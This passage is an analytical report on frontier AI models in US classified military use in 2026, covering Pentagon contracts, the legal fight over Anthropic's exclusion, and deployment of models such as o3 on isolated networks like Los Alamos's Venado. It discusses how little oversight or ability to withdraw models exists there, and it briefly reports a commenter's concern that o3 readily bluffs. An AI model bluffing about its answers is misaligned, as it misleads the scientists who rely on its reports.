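In that release, the Pentagon mainly announced agreements with eight companies to use their products on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Several of the companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for their own AI models. The Pentagon did not say how much money was involved.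 It said the companies would "provide resources" to deploy their products, which does not make clear who pays for the work.

The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. Having several suppliers makes it harder for a company to influence military use of its AI by threatening to leave. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon soon had classified agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

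### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI has published more about its terms than the Pentagon has. In June 2025 an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the company's policies prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons. Eight months later, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three narrower limits for classified work: the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

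The contract language that OpenAI quoted is looser than this summary. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon. The company runs its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearances work alongside the users. These controls could matter more than the contract's wording, since a company that runs the filters can see and block some misuse. But they are less relevant to targeting, because a model in a distant data centre can still help a human planner. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's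 models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* introduced principles that also apply to its existing Pentagon work. OpenAI rules out support for mass domestic surveillance, for uses that evade the law or oversight, and for the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". It does not require a person to approve every action by a weapon, and people may instead decide in advance what type of target the system can engage, where and for how long. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive operations.

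OpenAI calls the contract restrictions consistent with these principles. The two are compatible if "direct" means that the system acts without limits set by people. The red line does not keep OpenAI's models out of autonomous weapons altogether. The company's position has also changed greatly since June 2025, when its official described a ban on weapons work.

People now move between the Pentagon and AI companies, as they did between ARPA and MIT in Licklider's time. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives in national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board. Such people know what the military needs and how it is likely to use a loosely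 worded clause, but they may also be more inclined than outsiders to trust the military.

### Senator Warren's objections

Two days before OpenAI published its principles, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the agreements with the eight companies. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details beyond "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of every agreement by July 20. She also asked whether the terms were the same for all eight companies, whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon refused to Anthropic, and how the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model.

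She mainly argues that the law is too weak to serve as the limit. She wrote that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and its own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase she asked Hegseth to explain. The Pentagon also buys large commercial datasets that contain personal information about Americans. The law could therefore allow uses that most people would expect a contract to prohibit.

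OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and weapons as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the terms by rewriting a policy. The published wording supports this most clearly for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. On March 2, OpenAI announced new language against the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, and said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that nobody had formally signed the revision yet.

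The added language covers only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance. Warren asked about incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else. OpenAI's published terms do not clearly exclude incidental surveillance, and they would not bind the other seven companies. OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used.

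## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In August a federal court in California ruled the exclusion illegal, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under a different law. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept growing, and the National Security Agency kept using one of the company's models.

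### Two restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

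The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and CDAO signed the $200 million agreement of July 2025. The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI services contract.

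Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

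The Pentagon objected to any supplier having a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond the two limits. Still, a commander would understandably not want to depend on that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the Pentagon faces uncertainty in its operations if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but Hegseth went further than that.

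### From ultimatum to exclusion

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, the Treasury and the State Department were removing Claude, and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons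 had told Anthropic to stop work.

Michael then wrote a four-page memo dated March 2, and the next day Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon keep a risky supplier out of its national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 act on federal supply chain security, and Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls it rarely used. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

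Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under Section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On March 26 Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*) against interfering with military purchases during the war with Iran.

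### What the two laws cover

Under Section 3252, the danger has to come from "an adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. In her ruling of August 27, Lin read this as a law about secret attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. If it did, the Pentagon could apply the label to any company it found difficult.

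Michael's memo had described a more conventional danger, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. But the evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this account and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models.

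The definition in Section 4713 covers any person, not only an adversary, who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on this wording on September 25, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they held that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive, but did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 does, or that Anthropic had none.

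Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as Section 3252 and that the Pentagon had therefore used it unlawfully. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" support her reading because they suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary". Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about sabotage, but the change of wording is hard to dismiss as an accident.

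### Training as a supply chain risk

Intent mattered so much because the majority's argument was about how Anthropic trains Claude. The judges took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to quotations in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A developer arranges how its model behaves by training it. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, which denies users a function and could lead to deaths in combat. The majority therefore thought the Pentagon could reasonably see a risk, even if Anthropic never touched the model again after delivery. They wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

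Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Katsas noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad.

These incidents look like weaker evidence in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical review by the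 law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery.

The majority's concern has some basis even without these incidents, because nobody can predict from a model's training exactly what it will refuse, and tests cannot cover every situation in a war. But this is true of every frontier model, since all the main developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI arguably has more control over the military's use of its models than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, because OpenAI runs its own safety filters during that use. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic but not OpenAI, and the obvious difference is that OpenAI signed a contract allowing "all lawful purposes".

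### Speech and notice

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". The majority in Washington found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's views on AI. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

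The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin's case included Trump's and Hegseth's posts and a government-wide ban, which are hard to explain as a purchasing decision. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one designation that applied to the Pentagon's own supply chain. But according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, both cases rested on the same basic facts and record, so the two findings about motive are difficult to reconcile. Michael's March 4 email could support either finding. It suggests that the contract was the real issue, and also that he did not think Anthropic was about to sabotage anything.

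Lin ruled that the Pentagon should have heard Anthropic first, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Pentagon had skipped the advance procedures in Section 4713 but called this harmless, since a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The courts reached different conclusions because they understood the risk differently. Lin took it to be that Anthropic had a secret way into the Pentagon's systems, which an explanation from the company could have settled. The D.C. Circuit took it to be the way Anthropic trains Claude, and an explanation would not have resolved that objection because the company openly trains Claude to refuse some requests.

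The two courts also applied different standards to alternatives to exclusion. Both laws allow exclusion only if less drastic measures are not reasonably available. Lin found that the Pentagon's papers contained standard phrases saying none were, but no sign that anyone had considered the question. She thought the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude through the usual procedures. The majority in Washington accepted the Pentagon's explanation.

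### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on November 18. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government said the case raises no legal question of broad importance.

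The court had not decided on the petition by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are usually unlikely to succeed, but thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Lin's permanent injunction against the Section 3252 designation and the related orders remains in force.

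### What the ruling means for safety restrictions

If the September ruling stands, a developer that limits its models for safety reasons cannot expect its good intentions to protect it. Mondaq's analysis concludes that ordinary training, safety features and contractual limits on use could count as manipulation if they might deny the government something it needs. In principle, this would include training that the Pentagon presumably wants, such as training a model not to deceive its users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send unprotected staff into a war zone would also be a supply chain risk.

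The Pentagon does not have to designate every supplier that fits the definition, and it is unlikely to try. But developers can no longer be certain whether they will be excluded. That depends on whether the defence secretary thinks exclusion is necessary, and the court was willing to accept his judgment on a short record. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects to this uncertainty in particular.

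A developer could train a separate military model that refuses less, but Anthropic had already done so with Claude Gov. A developer could also decline to sell to the military at all. Neither court ordered Anthropic to change how it trains Claude, and the penalty under Section 4713 is the loss of Pentagon business, including work that comes through other contractors. A company with many commercial customers can probably bear that loss, but a start-up that depends on defence contracts could not, so it has good reason to accept "any lawful use" before anyone threatens it.

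### Removing Claude

On March 5, the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven, Palantir software that helps the military choose targets, had moved months earlier. Replacing a frontier model throughout the Pentagon's classified systems was therefore expected to take a little over half a year, even though other suppliers wanted the business.

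Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the talks with Anthropic, so he had an incentive to describe the move as a success. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to rely on any single model. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. His main complaint was that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his email, so his example is weak evidence about how the models compare.

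The effect on other contractors is less clear. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon asked some of them to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq, the rules prohibit Claude only in work on Pentagon contracts that include the exclusion, and contractors can still use it elsewhere. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs for a general ban in mid-October. The Pentagon had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for unrelated work, which may be more than the law allows.

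The National Law Review advises contractors to treat the exclusion as fully active anyway. Cautious companies may therefore drop Claude in more places than they have to. One of Anthropic's partners, for example, switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon.

### The NSA's exception

The government continued to use Anthropic's models. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, allowed the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article from May. The NSA, which collects foreign communications, is part of the Pentagon, so this exempted one of the department's own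 agencies from its ban.

Officials said the reason was a shortage of chips on secret networks. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed a recent Nvidia chip that the agencies lacked, while Mythos could also run on older ones.

The terms of the exception are more surprising than the exception itself. Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract that left out "any lawful use" and ruled out using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for those with other companies. So the government was ready to accept a limit close to one that the Pentagon had called unacceptable three months earlier. The limit restricts the NSA less than it would have restricted the Pentagon as a whole, because the law already limits the agency's spying on Americans. Even so, it is hard to argue that a contractual limit on surveillance is in itself a danger to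 national security. Lin similarly thought the government's talks with Anthropic over Mythos were inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and the government did not dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting. Lin noted that using the act would have required Hegseth to call Anthropic essential to national security, which contradicted his calling the company a threat days later.

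Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. This power is strong when the product already exists, so the government could probably have made Anthropic keep supplying Claude Gov, or supply it ahead of commercial customers.

It is much less clear that the act could have removed the two restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a company turn down a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were regular terms, since they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The Pentagon would presumably have replied that a supplier cannot use its terms to block an order for national defence.

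The act seems weakest as a way to make a company build something new. Its rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude retrained to refuse nothing would arguably be a different item. Even if a court disagreed, the order would bind the company but not its researchers, who could resign. Officials would also struggle to tell whether a poor result came from reluctance or from the difficulty of the work.

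The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. If that includes chips and data centres, a president could try to shift computing from a developer's training runs to defence work. This would affect frontier development far more than an order for a finished model, but Hegseth threatened only to compel Anthropic's services.

### Whether the exclusion changed Anthropic's development

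Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the designation. Losing billions would have been very serious at the end of 2025, before Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold in seven months. A $5 billion loss, for example, would be less than 8 percent of the annualised revenue that Reuters reported for July 2026.

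This growth does not prove that the measures were harmless. Lin gave the growth little weight because she had suspended most of the measures in March, before they could take full effect. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. But it was short of computing capacity, not customers. The *New York Times* article reports outages and limits on the use of Claude at peak hours. A company in that position can give a departing customer's capacity to another customer.

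There is no clear sign that Anthropic slowed its research either. It announced Mythos less than six weeks after Trump's order, although it must have done most of the training before then. It did pause some training that summer, but for its own safety reasons.

Moving abroad would not have solved much for Anthropic. Another government could offer offices, visas and contracts, but hardly any could offer enough computing power, so the company would probably have kept using American data centres.

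Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was the measure that could have forced a move or stopped the training. The Pentagon's suppliers include Amazon, which owns the chips at New Carlisle, and SpaceX, whose AI business rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May. If the ban had stood, both companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military, and Anthropic could have lost more than a thousand megawatts of computing capacity. The government conceded in court that no law authorised the ban, and Lin had already suspended it when SpaceX made the deal.

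## Frontier models on classified networks

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, copies of Claude were already running on the military's classified networks. They kept working, and Anthropic had no way to switch them off. The military reportedly used Claude in its attack on Iran even after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*.

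### Getting a model across the air gap

Most customers use a frontier model without holding a copy of it, by sending requests over the internet to a data centre where the developer or a cloud company runs it. The developer can block requests there or replace the model at short notice. An agency cannot send classified information to such a data centre, so the model has to run on a classified network instead.

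The first step is to copy the model's weights. They fit on ordinary storage drives, so a courier can carry them in, or staff can send them through a one-way data diode. The model then needs powerful chips inside the isolated network, on machines with their own accreditation. The developer also has to supply the software that runs the model and any filters it wants to use, because nothing inside the network can reach an outside service. After testing, staff can use the model from their desks much as they would use the public version.

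Updates have to take the same route, so the classified network's copy is only as current as the last delivery. A fault that the developer fixes for public users in a day could remain on the classified network for weeks or months.

Anthropic seems to have been the first company to put a large language model on a classified network. In late 2024 it made Claude available for data up to the Secret level on a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, according to Scientific American. The magazine adds the qualifier "by public accounts", and an agency could have installed another model earlier without announcing it.

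Once a model is on a classified network, its developer may be unable to see or control it, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. The company had told the appeals court in April 2026 that it had no "kill switch" for Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, relies on its own safety filters and cleared engineers. It does not explain how it updates the filters on an isolated network. Presumably new ones arrive by controlled transfer, and the engineers look at the results inside the network. If so, only a few employees can see what the military does with the model, and they could not describe a classified operation to a manager who lacks the right clearance.

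A company can sign an agreement before its models are running. When OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their deal in February 2026, OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

### Los Alamos and Venado

The delivery with the best public documentation went to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists built the first atomic bombs. The laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

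In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on a supercomputer called Venado. The laboratory planned from the start to move Venado to a classified network and share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the project.

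The journalist Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos a year later for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. Scientists first used o3 for many kinds of research. In August, by his account, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so that they could also use the model for weapons research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the move on August 28 but said only that it had happened earlier that year.

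The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it has data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Venado simulates how a weapon would behave under unusual stress or with a particular defect. The laboratory said the machine would also be used to research how plutonium ages and safeguards against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs its National Security AI Office, suggested that AI might help find a high explosive that does not go off when dropped.

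The move to the classified network interrupted several other scientific projects, which is one reason Los Alamos National Laboratory is getting two new supercomputers. The laboratory expects the first, Mission, to start in 2027 and work only on classified problems. The second, Vision, is for more open science and should follow in 2028, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA announces new supercomputer plans for Los Alamos* (2026).

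Who controls the weights is less clear. The laboratory has physical control, because they are on a government computer at a government site. OpenAI made the model and presumably still owns it. But the published accounts do not show whether OpenAI could demand the copy back, whether the laboratory may fine-tune it, or who would have to agree to either. They also do not mention a newer model on Venado, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has replaced o3 since 2025.

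In practice, OpenAI's main power is probably to withhold the next version. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Keating he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it." Such dependence would usually give a supplier a lot of influence, but OpenAI has already handed over the weights and cannot threaten to turn the model off.

### The agencies' chip shortage

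The chip shortage that led the White House to make an exception for the NSA also affected the CIA and other agencies that work on classified networks. These agencies do most of their classified AI work on networks run by Amazon Web Services, and in earlier years they had not budgeted enough for up-to-date facilities. According to the *New York Times* article of May 2026 that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, they lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, a 2025 chip that needs a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling.

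The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to pay for facilities that can support these chips. It was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner. As of May, Congress had yet to approve the $9 billion, and it is unclear whether it has since. Because the request was secret, Congress may have handled it in the classified part of the budget, where outsiders would not see the result.

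At the New Carlisle data centre's cost per megawatt, $9 billion would buy about 240 megawatts, or roughly a fifth of Colossus 2. The $800 million would buy about 21 megawatts. The real capacity would probably be lower, because secure buildings cost more. 240 megawatts could still run a frontier model for a very large number of analysts, but it would not give the agencies a training site comparable to those of the main developers.

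Amazon is spending more than the government has asked for. In 2025 it announced a $50 billion programme to upgrade its computing services for government customers. Many of those customers do not handle secrets, so perhaps only part of the money will go to classified networks.

According to the article, companies cannot quickly convert commercial data centres that already have the chips to classified use, because the buildings for the classified cloud are physically separate and have stricter security rules. A commercial site may share its halls, staff and connections among many customers. Before it could hold secrets, all of these would have to be separated from other customers' work, the staff would need security clearances, and the site would need accreditation. The chips may be the easiest thing to reuse, but they would still need a secure building with enough power and cooling.

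The agencies can do some of the work on unclassified networks instead. Former officials warned that this might expose secrets, and even a carefully worded question can reveal what an agency is interested in.

Another obstacle besides chips was that the NSA still needed its own agreement with OpenAI. Officials hoped the agency's contract with Anthropic would make that agreement easier to reach.

### Training on classified data

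Until 2026, as far as outsiders knew, language models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, an unnamed defence official told *MIT Technology Review* that the Pentagon was planning for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* notes that earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy.

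The official said the training would take place in accredited data centres and would combine a copy of a commercial model with the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and only with clearances. The Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget expected OpenAI and xAI to take part and thought Anthropic might not.

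Training a model on classified documents is riskier than letting it read them to answer a question. When a model reads a document, the network can first check whether the user is allowed to see it. Training spreads the information across billions of weights, and nobody can reliably find and delete a single secret there or prove that the model will never repeat it.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, worried mainly about leaks inside the Pentagon. According to Engadget, he warned that if the whole department shared one model, staff could get information they had no clearance for. For example, an analyst might ask about a harbour and receive an answer based on intercepted messages from a compartment she has no access to.

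The Pentagon could avoid this by training a separate model for each group of people with the same access. That would take more chips, which are scarce, and each model would learn from less data. The Pentagon could also train one model on everything and limit its use to the few people with access to all of that data. Either way, it would lose some of the advantage of a single model trained on the whole department's information.

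The plan would also separate the military versions from the commercial ones. Weights that may contain secrets would presumably be classified, so the company could not use the improved copy to develop its commercial models. When the company released a better commercial model, someone would have to bring it into the classified environment and repeat the training. The reports say who would own the data but not who would own the finished weights. Since the company made the model and the government supplied the secrets, each would probably want a veto over what the other did with the weights.

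A developer can adapt a model for the military without any of this, by training it on unclassified military material and teaching it to refuse less often. Ordinary models are sometimes a poor fit for military work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that is unreliable on some other details of the case, says the appeals court's record describes refusals involving classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic built Claude Gov to address such problems. OpenAI says it does not give the Pentagon models with "guardrails off", but that still allows considerable adjustment.

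The public does not know how far the classified training has gone. Vincent wrote in September 2026 about "government-tuned" models that had recently come online, but these were on GenAI.mil, which is not approved for classified information. A model with classified information in its weights would not be allowed to run there, so they are not evidence that the plan has succeeded. The March report relies on one official's account of something that was still under discussion. Since then, the trials on satellite images may have started or finished, or the Pentagon may have dropped the idea.

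### Behind the commercial frontier

The available evidence suggests that secret government laboratories are behind companies on frontier models, although people sometimes assume they are years ahead of the public.

In May 2026 the agencies lacked the chips to run models that any paying customer could use at home. Venado would probably have the same difficulty, since its Grace Hopper chips are a generation older than Grace Blackwell. Venado has 2,560 of these chips, each roughly equal to one H100, so Colossus 2 has almost 600 times as much computing power. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

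The NSA's access to Mythos gave it a better model than the public had, because Anthropic at first gave Mythos to only a few government agencies, banks and other organisations. Anthropic had the model even earlier and chose who else would get it. Early access puts an agency ahead of other customers, but the agency still depends on the developer.

Classified sites may also be ahead in narrow fields where they have data that nobody else has, such as the results of 1,000 nuclear tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory has used Venado to train a large model that predicts how and when materials will fracture. The laboratory called the early results promising and hoped to extend the model to experiments and physics simulations more broadly. This shows that the laboratory can train substantial models, but this one is a specialised scientific tool, not a competitor to ChatGPT.

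No public evidence shows anyone training a general-purpose frontier model at a classified site. The chip shortage is also a reason to doubt that it is happening in secret. A government with a hidden cluster large enough for frontier training could have used some of those chips to run ChatGPT for its analysts, but the White House instead made an exception to the ban on Anthropic.

This argument is not conclusive. The officials who spoke to the *New York Times* might not have known about a programme in another compartment, and an agency might refuse to lend its chips. But a secret frontier programme would also need hundreds of skilled researchers, in a field where companies pay extremely well and notice when people leave. It seems much more likely that the government is, as it appears, buying models from companies and trying to find somewhere to run them.

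The gap could narrow. Mission will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which is newer than Grace Blackwell. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) reported the first Vera server arriving for a test bed that summer. The Pentagon has also asked for large data centres of its own. For now, though, building and accrediting a secure site takes a long time compared with the interval between new models.

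### What isolation does to a halt

If every developer stopped training tomorrow, o3 could continue to run on Venado, as could every model copy on the Pentagon's networks. This would not breach a halt on training more capable models, but a military would keep whatever capability it had when the halt began. In contrast, a court order could cut off all customers' access to models that a company serves over the internet.

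If the Pentagon goes ahead with training on classified data, cleared staff will fine-tune frontier models in buildings that outsiders may not enter. A halt that covered only large training runs would not stop this work, so progress might continue at these sites. The gains would probably be modest with the chips the agencies had in 2026, and the agencies would have no new commercial models to start from. With several hundred more megawatts of computing capacity, fine-tuning could become a serious loophole.

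Isolation also makes it harder to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A developer that discovers a fault can fix or remove the public version itself, but has to ask the military to fix or remove the classified one. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but does not say what would then happen to the copies already on classified networks. Its engineers would presumably leave and its filters would stop getting updates, so if the Pentagon kept using the model, it would do so with less supervision.

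After van der Weij drew attention to the Vox article in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a commenter was alarmed at how readily o3 bluffs and hoped the laboratory used it only for tasks where someone could check the answer. This is one reader's opinion of the model. But if the commenter is right, only users at the three laboratories could notice the bluffing there, and much of what they noticed would be secret.

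Independent evaluators could not easily test models on classified networks. They would need clearances, a sponsor and permission to enter the facilities, and could publish little of what they found. They can test the public version of the same model, but the results might not apply to a military version, which may refuse fewer requests or have been trained on different data. The government can test a model before accepting delivery. Public accounts do not make clear whether any independent body has tested a military version on a classified network.

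This leaves much of the judgement about risk to the laboratory's own staff. Geoff Fairchild, the deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Keating that he had never discussed the probability of an AI catastrophe with his colleagues. They may be right to think that o3 poses no such danger, but if they don't discuss the question, they may be slow to recognise a later model that does.

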